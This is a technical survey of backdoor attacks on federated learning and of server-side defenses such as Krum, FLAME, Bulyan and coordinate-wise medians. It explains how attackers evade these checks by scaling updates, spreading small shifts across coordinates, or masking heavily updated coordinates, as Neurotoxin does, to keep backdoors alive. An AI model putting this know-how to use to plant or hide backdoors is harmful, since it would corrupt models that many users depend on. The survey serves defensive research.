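# Federated learning backdoors that target a few layers or rarely updated coordinates

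## Federated backdoors and the checks a server runs on whole updates

Federated learning trains a single machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. A central server sends the current model to participants, called clients, which may be phones, banks or hospitals. Each client trains its copy on its own data and sends back the result, and the server merges the results into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They designed it with phones in mind, where the useful data, such as typed messages and photographs, are private and bulky. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) report in *FLTrust* that Google has since used it for next-word prediction on its Android keyboard, WeBank for credit-risk prediction, and more than ten drug companies for drug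 discovery.

The server never sees the training data, so it cannot directly check whether a client trained honestly. An attacker who controls a few clients can use this to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour of the model that appears only when an input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the *trigger*. The server can still inspect the models that clients send back. From 2017 on, researchers proposed screens that reduce each client's contribution to a distance, a length, an angle or a cluster label, but these screens can miss a change that the attacker concentrates in a few layers or parameters.

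### One round of federated averaging

Training runs in rounds. In round $t$ the server holds a global model $w_t$, which is a long list of numbers, and sends it to $n$ clients that it picks at random. Client $i$ has $N_i$ training examples. Starting from $w_t$, it makes several passes of gradient descent over them and arrives at a local model $w_i$. The difference $\Delta_i = w_i - w_t$ is the client's *update*. The server adds the weighted average of the updates to the old model:

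$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{N_i}{N}\,\Delta_i, \qquad N = \sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i .$$

McMahan and colleagues named this rule federated averaging, or FedAvg. They wrote it as an average of the local models, which gives the same result. Security papers often replace the weights $N_i/N$ with equal weights of $1/n$. Each client reports how much data it has, so a malicious client can overstate the amount to gain influence, as Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) point out in *FLAME*.

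Averaging the parameters of several neural networks can produce a network that does not work. McMahan and colleagues averaged pairs of digit classifiers, each trained on its own 600 images. The averaged model was bad when the two classifiers started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same ones, it had lower loss on the full training set than either classifier. Federated averaging resembles the second case because every client starts the round from the same $w_t$.

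One small network in that paper takes a 28 by 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit as 784 numbers, passes them through two hidden layers of 200 units each, and produces ten outputs, one per digit. Each *layer* multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and, except at the output, applies a simple non-linear function. A *coordinate* is a single parameter (one weight or one bias) or the matching entry of an update.

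| Layer | Weights | Biases | Coordinates | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden | 784 × 200 | 200 | 157,000 | 78.8% |
| Second hidden | 200 × 200 | 200 | 40,200 | 20.2% |
| Output | 200 × 10 | 10 | 2,010 | 1.0% |
| Whole network | | | 199,210 | 100% |

To compare clients, the server flattens all the matrices in each update into one vector, in a fixed order. Here that vector has 199,210 entries, and the last 2,010 belong to the output layer.

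Honest clients return different updates because their data differ. If the training examples were assigned to clients at random, each client's loss would equal the global loss on average. This is the IID (independent and identically distributed) case. Any other distribution is *non-IID*, which is normal in federated learning. For example, the EMNIST digits that Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) use in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* come from 3,383 people with different handwriting, and each person is one client. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) observe in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that local models trained on non-IID data overfit and drift away from the global model, and that their weights differ noticeably from one another. A server that looks for odd updates has to distinguish them from this normal variation.

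### Planting a backdoor

The basic attack predates its use in federated learning. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays an outside company to train a network. They trained a digit classifier that read clean digits accurately but misread any image with a small "x" in the corner. They also built a classifier for American street signs that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign bore a sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. This classifier lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean images. In this type of attack, called training-set poisoning, the attacker adds images that carry the trigger, gives them the wrong label, and trains as usual. The effect is like adding a second network that detects the trigger and overrules the first, but poisoned training encodes this behavior in the first network's weights, so the architecture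 stays as the customer ordered it.

The attacker wants accuracy on clean inputs to stay high because whoever receives the model may test it. In the setting Gu and colleagues describe, a customer tests the delivered model on held-out data and rejects it if accuracy falls below a target. A federated server can run a similar check on uploaded models, which Nguyen and colleagues note is enough to defeat attacks that merely damage the model. A backdoored model passes this check because the validation images don't contain the trigger.

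In the federated setting, the attacker controls more of the training process, though less of the training data. In the threat model of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, which later papers largely share, a malicious client controls its local data, its training procedure and settings such as the learning rate. It can also edit the finished weights before sending them and change its behaviour from round to round. It cannot control the server's aggregation rule or the honest clients' training. Defense papers usually also assume that fewer than half of the clients are malicious.

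Averaging dilutes a single poisoned update, so the attacker enlarges it. With $n$ equally weighted clients, an update multiplied by $n$ returns to its original size when the server averages. If training has nearly converged and the honest updates are small, the new global model is close to the attacker's own. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. In their experiments, one attacker selected in one round brought the global model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, 8 compromised clients were enough for 50% backdoor accuracy, while poisoning the data alone took 400. Many of their triggers were "semantic", meaning natural features such as a car's purple paint that require no image editing. Papers comparing defenses usually use a pixel pattern as the baseline and label it BadNets.

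A second common baseline, the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), splits the trigger among the malicious clients. Each client trains on one piece, and the attacker presents the assembled trigger only at test time. In *DBA*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) compared their method with centralized attacks, in which every malicious client trains on the same complete trigger. *DBA-DFL* (2025) applies this splitting to decentralized federated learning, where clients exchange models without a central server.

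Papers report the outcome with four metrics. *Main-task accuracy* is the share of clean test inputs that the global model classifies correctly. *Backdoor success rate*, which some papers call attack success rate or backdoor accuracy, is the share of triggered inputs that the global model assigns to the attacker's label. The *acceptance rates* of malicious and honest clients measure the defense itself. Each is the share of that group's updates that the defense lets into the average, ideally 0% for malicious clients and 100% for honest ones.

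### Distance, length and angle

Plain averaging has no protection against even one dishonest client. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that if a server combines the clients' vectors in any fixed weighted sum, a client that knows what the others send can make the total equal any vector it chooses. (A "Byzantine" machine is one that may behave arbitrarily.) The server could instead adopt the one submitted vector with the smallest summed squared distance to all the others. This rule withstands one attacker but fails against two. The first sends a vector so remote that it moves the centre of the whole group away from the honest vectors, and the second submits that centre, which the server then selects.

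Blanchard and colleagues' rule, Krum, leaves the remote vectors out of the sum. Suppose at most $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious. Client $i$ gets the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal{N}(i)$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates nearest to $\Delta_i$. The server applies the single update with the lowest score and discards the rest. With ten clients and one possible attacker, each score adds up seven squared distances. The proof that this works requires $2f+2<n$, and it also requires the honest vectors to be independent draws from one distribution, bunched tightly around the true gradient. For ten clients and one attacker the condition works out to a gradient about 4.8 times as long as the typical deviation of an honest vector from it. That is a lot to ask of noisy training, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues objected early on that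 federated learning violates the assumption of identical distributions by design.

Using one update in ten also wastes most of the honest clients' work. MultiKrum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, and Krum is the case $m=1$. Practitioners came to prefer MultiKrum, although for years nobody had proved it robust. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Byzantine Machine Learning* that the squared distance between its output and the average of the honest updates is at most a constant times the variance of the honest updates. For any aggregation rule, that constant is at least $f/(n-2f)$, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ the number of attackers. With ten clients and one attacker, this minimum is one eighth. The bound grows with the variance of the honest updates, so the output may stray further when the clients' data differ more.

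The length of an update is easier to police than its distance from the others, and an update that an attacker has multiplied by $n$ is conspicuously long. Norm clipping shortens every update that exceeds a bound $M$ and leaves the others alone:

$$\Delta_i \;\longmapsto\; \frac{\Delta_i}{\max\left(1,\; \lVert \Delta_i \rVert / M\right)} .$$

Sun and colleagues tested a bound $M$ on the norm of each update, using EMNIST with 30 clients per round. One attacker in every round tried to make the model read certain writers' 7s as 1s. In most rounds, nine out of ten honest updates had a norm below 2. A bound of 3 suppressed the backdoor with almost no effect on main-task accuracy. A bound of 5 did not suppress it, but adding a little Gaussian noise to the parameters helped. The test favored the attacker by assuming that the attacker knows $M$. However, they concede that their attack may not be the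 best one available within the bound, which makes the test easier on the defense. They give no rule for choosing $M$ or the amount of noise.

Krum and clipping both leave the server without any idea of its own about which direction training should take. FLTrust provides one. The server collects a small clean "root dataset", on the order of 100 examples, trains on it each round just as a client would, and obtains its own update $\Delta_0$. It then gives each client a trust score, the cosine of the angle between the two updates with negative values set to zero:

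$$TS_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_0}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert\, \lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}\right), \qquad
\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j} \sum_i TS_i\, \frac{\lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}\, \Delta_i .$$

An update that points in the same direction as the server's gets a score of 1, and one at a right angle or more to it gets 0 and is excluded. The second formula also rescales every update to the length of $\Delta_0$, which shortens enlarged updates and lengthens short ones. Because most clients receive a weight rather than being accepted or rejected, acceptance rates describe FLTrust less well than they describe Krum.

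Cao and colleagues report that with 60% of clients malicious, a digit classifier trained with FLTrust kept its test error at 0.04, the same as FedAvg without any attack, even when they optimised the attack against FLTrust's formula. But the optimised attack pushed the global model in the wrong direction and did not plant a backdoor. Their test with a trigger used the older method of enlarging the poisoned update, which FLTrust's rescaling step directly cancels. FLTrust also depends on root data that do not differ too much from the clients' data.

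FLAME combines angle and length. Nguyen and colleagues reason that a backdoored model may stand out by its direction, by its length, or by neither, and they give each case its own step. First the server computes the cosine distance between every pair of local models, each flattened into one vector:

$$c_{ij} = 1 - \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\lVert w_i \rVert\, \lVert w_j \rVert} .$$

FLAME passes these distances to HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points by density and marks isolated ones as outliers. It requires a cluster to contain at least $n/2+1$ clients, so only one cluster can exist. The server presumes that this cluster is the honest majority and excludes all other clients from the round. Earlier clustering defenses always split the clients into two groups and discarded the smaller one. This removed honest updates when no attacker was present and let an attacker confuse the split by planting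 several different backdoors at once.

In the second step, the server clips each remaining update to $S_t$, the median norm of all $n$ updates. It includes the rejected updates in the median because, with an honest majority, that median always falls within the range of honest norms. The server then averages the clipped updates, adds the average to $w_t$, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma = \lambda S_t$ to every parameter. The noise is meant to counter malicious models that resemble honest ones in both direction and length, which Nguyen and colleagues do not expect the clustering to catch. Because noise lowers main-task accuracy, the server clusters and clips first to reduce the amount needed. The proof that ties large angles and lengths to the amount of noise a model needs covers only linear models, and the support for deep networks is experimental.

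These filters work against the two baseline attacks. In *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023) used 100 clients, ten of them malicious, with ten clients training in each round. The clients trained ResNet18, an 18-layer network, on non-IID data from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Filter | Attack | Malicious updates accepted | Honest updates accepted |
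|---|---|---|---|
| MultiKrum | BadNets | 3.0% | 44.11% |
| MultiKrum | DBA | 0.5% | 44.39% |
| FLAME | BadNets | 5.58% | 74.86% |
| FLAME | DBA | 3.5% | 75.06% |

The 44% acceptance rate for honest updates is about the highest this rule can reach. It keeps four updates out of ten, so when one of the ten is malicious, it accepts at most four of the nine honest ones, or 44.4%. The gap between the two columns is a better guide to how well a filter works, and it is wide for both filters. *DOPA* (2025) still tested its single-client attack against both norm clipping and FLAME.

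All four methods also need the server to read individual updates. Some federated systems prevent this with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates. Sun and colleagues suggest that clients could prove in encrypted form that their update's norm is within bounds, but doing so efficiently was still a research problem in 2019.

Where the server can read the updates, it reads each one as a single vector. A squared distance is a sum with one term per coordinate, and so are a squared norm and the product inside a cosine. For the digit network, the distance that goes into a Krum score splits up as

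$$\lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2 = \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2_{\text{hidden 1}} + \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2_{\text{hidden 2}} + \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2_{\text{output}} ,$$

and Krum uses only the total. FLAME computes two such totals, an angle and a length, each over the full vector. The server's response covers the whole client as well: it keeps or drops the entire update, or multiplies all 199,210 coordinates by the same factor. Every client gets one verdict, and the verdict rests on a statistic over all its parameters at once.

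## Changes in a few coordinates that distance checks miss (2017 to 2019)

The theorem that Blanchard and colleagues proved for Krum in 2017 limits how far its output can stray from the vector $g$ to which honest contributions average out. Suppose each honest client sends $g$ plus random noise with standard deviation $s$ in each of the $d$ coordinates. The noise then has a typical length of $\sqrt{d}\,s$. On average, Krum's output stays within a radius of

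$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,s$$

around $g$. The factor $\eta$ depends only on the number of clients $n$ and the number of attackers $f$, and was about 4.8 in the earlier example. If the radius is shorter than $g$ itself, the output points on average less than a right angle away from $g$. Under some further technical conditions, training then converges to a point where the gradient vanishes.

This leaves two weaknesses for an attacker to exploit. First, the radius measures length over the whole vector, so the theorem permits an error of a given length whether it is spread over all coordinates or confined to one. Second, a neural network's loss has many points where the gradient vanishes, and some of them belong to useless models. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018), co-written by two of Krum's four inventors, exploited both a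 year later. Its attacker reads the honest contributions, averages them, and shifts one coordinate of the average by $\gamma$, the largest shift that the server's rule accepts. Every client the attacker controls sends the resulting vector. An attacker who cannot read the other contributions can estimate the honest average from its own data. Later attacks on federated learning also use an honest average as their centre.

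### Why the room grows with the square root of d

The attack works because the honest average is closer to every honest vector than the honest vectors are to one another. Two honest vectors each carry their own noise, so their squared difference is about $2s^2$ in each coordinate and $2ds^2$ in total. The noise largely cancels in the average, which therefore lies only about $ds^2$ from each honest vector. An attacker at the average has $ds^2$ to spare before it looks any more remote than an honest client. Moving one coordinate by $\gamma$ adds $\gamma^2$ to the squared distance:

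$$ds^2 + \gamma^2 \le 2ds^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \gamma \le \sqrt{d}\,s .$$

An attacker can make a larger change against Krum, because identical malicious vectors are at distance zero from each other. El Mhamdi and colleagues analyzed the case with the most attackers that Krum allows, $n = 2f+3$, where each score is the sum of $f+1$ squared distances. For a malicious vector, $f-1$ of these distances are zero and the other two are to honest vectors, so its score is about $2(ds^2+\gamma^2)$. An honest vector scores about $(f+1)\cdot 2ds^2$. The malicious score is lower as long as $\gamma$ is below roughly $\sqrt{f}\,\sqrt{d}\,s$. The derivation assumes normally distributed noise and uses several approximations, and they present it as a guide to the scale of the problem, not as an exact threshold.

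They tested the attack on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a network of about 80,000 parameters. Thirty honest and 27 malicious machines sent gradients to a server, so $n=2f+3$. By the formula above, the attacker could move one coordinate by roughly 1,470 standard deviations. The attack ran for only the first 50 of 1,000 training rounds, but under Krum the model had not recovered by the end. The same happened with a related rule that selects the vector with the smallest summed distance to all the others. On CIFAR-10, they used a network of about a million parameters, with 21 honest and 18 malicious machines, and the attack ran throughout training. The model trained under Krum lost 33% of its accuracy, and the related rule produced no useful model.

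One distance-based rule, which averages the $n-f$ vectors that lie closest together, held up in both tests. But finding those vectors requires comparing every possible subset. El Mhamdi and colleagues estimated that one round with 57 machines would take more than five months, so they tested the rule with 11. The damage to Krum also depended on the learning rate, which sets how far the model moves in each round. In a second MNIST test, with 9 malicious machines out of 39, Krum failed at a high learning rate. It withstood the attack at a rate five times lower, but training became too slow to be useful.

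Throughout, El Mhamdi and colleagues aimed to ruin the model rather than plant a backdoor. A backdoor has to leave the model accurate on clean inputs, and making a single weight enormous would be a poor way to do that. Their machines also drew their data from one distribution, unlike most federated clients. The geometry still applies to backdoors, since an attacker can use the distance that the check allows on any set of coordinates.

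### The same room in a larger network

ResNet18, the network in which Zhuang and colleagues compared filters, has about 11.17 million parameters when used to classify images into ten classes. Its last layer has 5,120 weights, less than 0.05% of the total. The following figures are calculated for illustration and assume independent noise with the same standard deviation $s$ in every coordinate, and one attacker who uses exactly the spare squared distance, $ds^2$.

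| Where the attacker puts the change | Coordinates changed | Shift in each |
|---|---|---|
| One weight | 1 | about 3,300 $s$ |
| The last layer's weights | 5,120 | about 47 $s$ |
| The whole network | 11.17 million | $s$ |

In all three rows, the malicious update is about as far from each honest update as two honest updates are from each other, a squared distance of about $2ds^2$, so a distance check over the whole update gives the same result for all three. If the server checked only the last layer, the squared distance between two honest clients would be $2 \times 5{,}120\,s^2$, and the squared distance from an honest client to the second row's attacker would be more than a thousand times as large.

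Norm clipping does not help much here. An honest update has a squared length of about $\lVert g\rVert^2 + ds^2$, where $ds^2$ comes from noise. The malicious update has almost no noise but puts the same $ds^2$ into its chosen coordinates. Unless $g$ is large in those coordinates, the two lengths are nearly equal, and clipping to the median length would leave the malicious update almost unchanged.

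Angles hide a concentrated change in the same way. Suppose a client adds to its update a component at right angles to it, with 10% of its length. The cosine between the old and new updates is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.1^2}} \approx 0.995 ,$$

an angle of less than six degrees. Now suppose that the whole addition falls in one layer, which holds 2% of the update's squared length, and that it is also at right angles to the update within that layer. The cosine computed on that layer alone is

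$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02}{0.02+0.01}} \approx 0.82 ,$$

or about 35 degrees. The server could easily overlook the first angle among the ordinary differences between clients, while the second might stand out, depending on how much honest clients differ in that layer.

These differences matter because every shift in the table is a multiple of $s$. If honest clients disagree twice as much, the attacker can move each coordinate twice as far. The MultiKrum guarantee of Bareilles and colleagues also weakens as the honest variance grows. It uses the sum of that variance over all coordinates, so it allows the error to be concentrated in a few of them. For ten clients, one attacker and an average over nine updates, their bounds place the worst-case ratio of squared error to variance between 0.5 and about 2.6.

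In federated learning, much of the variance in updates comes from the clients' data. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) point out in *SpectralKrum* that honest updates can split into several groups, and that Krum may then jump from one group to another or select an attacker's update that lies between them. They ran seven kinds of attack on CIFAR-10, with the images divided so unevenly that a client might hold only some of the ten classes. Krum averaged 26 to 28% accuracy across the attacks, worse than taking the median of each coordinate.

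### Taking one coordinate at a time

Rules that treat each coordinate separately appeared in early 2018, at about the same time as the attack. In *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) described a round as a table with one row per client and one column per coordinate. In the older threat model, false values fill the malicious clients' rows. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta allowed false values anywhere in the table, as long as no column has more than $q$ of them. They called a rule *dimensionally Byzantine resilient* if, under these conditions, its output points on average less than a right angle away from $g$ and the size of the output stays under control.

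Krum doesn't meet this definition. Suppose there are ten clients, and the first client's first coordinate is false, the second client's second coordinate is false, and so on. Each coordinate then has at most one false value across the clients, but every client's vector contains one. Krum returns one of these vectors, so its output always includes a false value, which can be as large as the attacker likes. The same is true of any rule that selects a single client's vector. This failure differs slightly from the one that El Mhamdi and colleagues exploited, because it requires false values in every client's vector. Tampering with messages in transit could cause that, but an attacker in federated learning normally controls only some of the clients. The stricter definition is still useful because the rules that satisfy it limit the error in every coordinate.

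The simplest such rule is the *coordinate-wise median*. For each coordinate $k$, the server sorts the clients' values and takes the middle one:

$$\Delta[k] = \operatorname{median}\{\Delta_1[k], \ldots, \Delta_n[k]\} .$$

If fewer than half the values are false, the median lies between the smallest and largest honest values. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta proved that its mean squared error in a coordinate is at most $n-q$ times the honest variance. With ten clients and one attacker, the typical error is therefore at most $3s$. Sending a value of $3{,}300\,s$ moves the median no further than sending one just above the largest honest value. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta also proposed averaging the $n-q$ values nearest to the median, which uses more of the honest clients' values.

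To test the definition, they trained a digit classifier with 20 machines. For each of the first 1,000 coordinates, they flipped four bits in the number sent by one machine. Only the median and the average around the median withstood this attack. Krum and MultiKrum got stuck at bad solutions however many attackers the server assumed. But when six of the 20 machines sent the negative sum of all honest gradients, multiplied by a huge factor, training with the median ended in a bad solution, while MultiKrum did nearly as well as with no attack.

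Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed the median together with the *coordinate-wise trimmed mean*. In each coordinate, the trimmed mean discards the $b$ largest and the $b$ smallest values and averages the rest:

$$\Delta[k] = \frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{i\in U_k}\Delta_i[k] ,$$

where $U_k$ contains the clients whose values remain in coordinate $k$. With ten clients and $b=1$, the server averages eight values. A client can lose its value in one coordinate and keep it in the next, so the server no longer accepts or rejects an update as a whole. The trimmed mean needs an upper limit on the number of attackers, because $b$ has to be at least that large. The median needs no such number, but its error bound has an extra term that matters when each client holds little data.

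In one of their experiments, 40 machines trained a simple digit classifier, and 5% of them replaced each label $y$ with $9-y$, so that a 0 became a 9. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% with plain averaging, but reached 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean. The false labels produced gradients of moderate size, which makes this a fairer test than one with very large values. However, the images were assigned to the machines at random, and the theory likewise assumes that all clients draw their data from one distribution.

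### Bulyan combines both kinds of check

El Mhamdi and colleagues published a defense, *Bulyan*, along with their attack. The server repeatedly runs a distance-based rule such as Krum, each time moving the selected vector into a separate set, until the set holds $n-2f$ vectors. It then finds the median of each coordinate within this set and averages the $n-4f$ values closest to it. Bulyan requires $n \ge 4f+3$, so fewer than a quarter of the clients may be malicious.

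The first step guards against vectors that are remote as a whole, and the second against single coordinates that are out of line. Because most of the vectors in the set are honest, the median of each coordinate lies between honest values, and the server averages only values close to it. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that in any coordinate the output differs from an honest client's value by an amount of order

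$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d}} .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the size of the noise over the whole vector, or $\sqrt{d}\,s$ in the notation above. If the noise is spread evenly, the bound is therefore a fixed multiple of $s$, the ordinary noise in one coordinate. In the ResNet18 example, the amount an attacker can shift a single weight falls from thousands of standard deviations to a few.

In the tests with 9 malicious machines out of 39, training with Bulyan was as accurate as averaging only the honest gradients, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Bulyan slows training somewhat because, with these numbers, its second step averages only three of the 39 values for each coordinate, which makes the result noisier than a full average. When no attacker was present, Bulyan learned more slowly than averaging if each machine computed its gradient from only a few images, but the difference was small with 24 images per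 machine on MNIST and 36 on CIFAR-10. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019), in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, then presented a faster version, multi-Bulyan, whose speed relative to plain averaging equals the share of honest machines.

Limiting the error in each coordinate does not keep the total error small. If an attacker can move each of the $d$ coordinates by $s$, the whole vector moves by $\sqrt{d}\,s$. In *Cronus*, Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2019) compared the error bounds for Krum, the median and Bulyan and found a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ in all three. They concluded that clients should stop sending parameters and instead send their models' predictions on a shared public dataset, which form a much shorter vector. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) explains that an attacker can force an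 error proportional to $\sqrt{d}$ on both the median and the trimmed mean if the honest gradients are known only to have limited variance in every direction. The best possible rules avoid this factor.

### Small shifts in every coordinate

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that moves every coordinate by a small amount, whereas the designers of these defenses had assumed that an attacker must change at least one parameter by a large amount. The malicious clients estimate each coordinate's mean and standard deviation from their own training, then all send the same vector, with each coordinate a fixed number of standard deviations from its mean. They don't need access to the honest clients' data, but the attack assumes that those data come from the same distribution as their own.

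A group of identical values slightly off centre is hard for a coordinate-wise rule to remove. Baruch and colleagues give the example of 50 clients, 24 of them malicious, where the attackers need two more clients to form a majority of 26. In almost any coordinate, at least two of the 26 honest clients will lie far out on the attackers' side. If the attackers choose a value between those two and the rest, their value becomes the median. Baruch and colleagues calculate that this lets the 24 attackers move 1.75 standard deviations from the mean. With a smaller share of attackers, the malicious values may not reach the median, but they still fall within the honest range, and a rule that averages values near the median will include many of them.

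Krum fails because, as the last row of the ResNet18 table shows, a shift of one standard deviation in every coordinate uses up exactly the spare $ds^2$. The malicious vector is then no further from the honest ones than they are from each other, and identical copies lower its score further. Bulyan has both problems. In the main experiments, 12 of 51 clients were malicious, the most that Bulyan permits. If all 12 pass its first step, they make up 44% of the 27 vectors left for the second.

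Small shifts can do harm because they point the same way in every round, while honest noise tends to cancel out. To isolate this effect, Baruch and colleagues had all clients shift their parameters, with no defense in place. A shift of half a standard deviation reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 59.6% to 28.4%. They then compared defenses when a fifth of the clients shifted their parameters by one standard deviation. Krum lost 66% of its original accuracy, Bulyan 52% and the trimmed mean 45%. Plain averaging lost only 28%, because the honest majority diluted the shift.

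The attacker can also use this method to plant a backdoor. The attacker trains a model on images with the trigger, using a penalty to keep each parameter close to the honest mean, and then clips any parameter that still lies outside the permitted range. In this test, the range was only 0.2 standard deviations on either side of the mean. The trigger was a bright 5-by-5-pixel square in the upper left corner, and the target label was 0. Of the 51 clients, 12 were malicious.

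| Server's rule | Backdoor success rate, MNIST | Backdoor success rate, CIFAR-10 | Main-task accuracy, MNIST | Main-task accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, no attack | – | – | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| Averaging | 36.9% | 7.3% | 96.0% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 100% | 80.7% | 95.3% | 55.6% |
| Bulyan | 99.9% | 84.3% | 95.3% | 51.9% |
| Krum | 100% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 52.5% |

The backdoor reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on MNIST and by four to eight points on CIFAR-10. A server might notice the larger drop if it knew what accuracy to expect, but Baruch and colleagues argue that a server training for a new task would not know. The published version of *A Little Is Enough* adds CIFAR-100, a hundred-class version of the task, and the backdoor lowered accuracy there too. All the clients drew on the same distribution, which should have made honest updates as similar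 as they get. When client data differ, the standard deviations grow and the permitted range widens.

Plain averaging performed best in most of these tests, but a server can't safely use it because a single client can control the average. Averaging also failed against one version of the attack on MNIST, in which Baruch and colleagues let the malicious clients move a full standard deviation and gave the backdoor more weight in training. The averaged model reached 95.6% accuracy on clean digits, and the backdoor succeeded 100% of the time.

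## Backdoors in coordinates that honest clients rarely change (2022 and 2023)

In Baruch and colleagues' attack, malicious clients took part in every round of training. A real attacker may control a few phones for only a short time. Honest clients keep training after those phones are gone, and their updates can erase the backdoor before anyone deploys the model, even if it passed every check in the round it arrived. In 2022, researchers began to choose a backdoor's coordinates to help it survive this later training.

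### Why backdoors fade

Honest clients remove a backdoor without knowing that it exists. In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) explain this with an attacker who needs to change only one weight. The attacker raises the weight and leaves. In any later round, the honest clients may lower it again because a lower value fits their own data better. If the ordinary task uses that weight, every round carries some risk of undoing the change. For illustration, if the rounds are independent, a 5% risk per round gives the change an even chance of lasting about 14 rounds, and a 1% risk gives it an even chance of lasting about 69.

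To compare attacks, Zhang and colleagues defined the *lifespan* of a backdoor. Let $t$ count the rounds after the attacker's last one, and let $A_t$ be the backdoor success rate in round $t$. The lifespan is

$$\ell = \max\{\,t : A_t > \kappa\,\},$$

with the threshold $\kappa$ normally at 50%. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for federated backdoors, uses the same threshold. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (2026) defines a similar quantity, the largest number of consecutive honest steps that a model can take before the success rate falls below the attacker's target.

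A backdoor can keep working after its lifespan ends. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the success rate of an ordinary attack fell below 50% after 11 rounds and reached zero after 24. The success rate of their own attack fell below 50% after 67 rounds and was still above zero after 170. *STAIN-FL* (2026), a study of sparse attacks on federated surveillance systems, also found that a backdoor's success rate can settle at a lower level that is still useful to the attacker, and that honest training alone did not remove the backdoor.

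### Keeping off the heavy hitters

Research on gradient compression had already shown that a few coordinates, the *heavy hitters*, account for most of the norm of the honest clients' combined update. Zhang and colleagues' attack, Neurotoxin, avoids changing those coordinates so that later honest updates are less likely to disturb the backdoor.

The attacker can't see the next honest update, but every selected client receives the global model. Subtracting one round's model from the next gives the last global update,

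$$G_t = w_t - w_{t-1},$$

which serves as an estimate of what honest clients will do next. The attacker lists the $k\%$ of coordinates where $G_t$ is largest in absolute value. It then trains on poisoned data as usual, except that before each step it sets the gradient to zero in the listed coordinates. The finished update is therefore exactly zero there. This adds one line to an ordinary poisoning attack.

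The invented example below has ten coordinates, and the attacker masks the two largest. For simplicity, the attacker's values are shown as they stand after the server averages the updates.

| Coordinate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last global update | 0.02 | −0.90 | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| Poisoned change, no mask | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.30 | 0.25 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
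| Poisoned change, masked | 0.10 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Coordinates 2 and 6 hold 99% of the squared length of the global update and 64% of the squared length of the unmasked poisoned change. If the next honest update resembles the last one, it reverses the sign of the attacker's changes in both, from 0.50 to −0.40 and from −0.30 to 0.10. A backdoor that relied on them would probably break after one round. In the other eight coordinates, honest training moves each value by at most 0.06, and every poisoned change keeps its sign. The masked attacker has to build the whole backdoor from those eight. The table simply deletes two entries, but in practice the attacker would train over repeated steps, which let the remaining weights make up for the missing ones.

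Two masked coordinates out of ten is a far larger share than the attack uses. The mask is small, and descriptions of Neurotoxin often get this the wrong way round. *FedSurrogate* (2026), for example, describes the attack as changing only the bottom $k\%$ of coordinates. Zhang and colleagues' own wording invites the mistake, because they call the permitted coordinates the "bottom-k%" as well. But their algorithm masks the top $k\%$ and leaves everything else free. They varied the mask in a word-prediction task with three sets of trigger phrases, and measured these lifespans, in rounds, after 80 attacked rounds:

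| Trigger phrases about | No mask | 1% | 3% | 5% | 15% | 25% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalities | 44 | 131 | 122 | 197 | 132 | 49 | 6 |
| Skin colours | 78 | 120 | 187 | 123 | 22 | 4 | 1 |
| Roads in named places | 124 | 302 | 292 | 235 | 51 | 24 | 16 |

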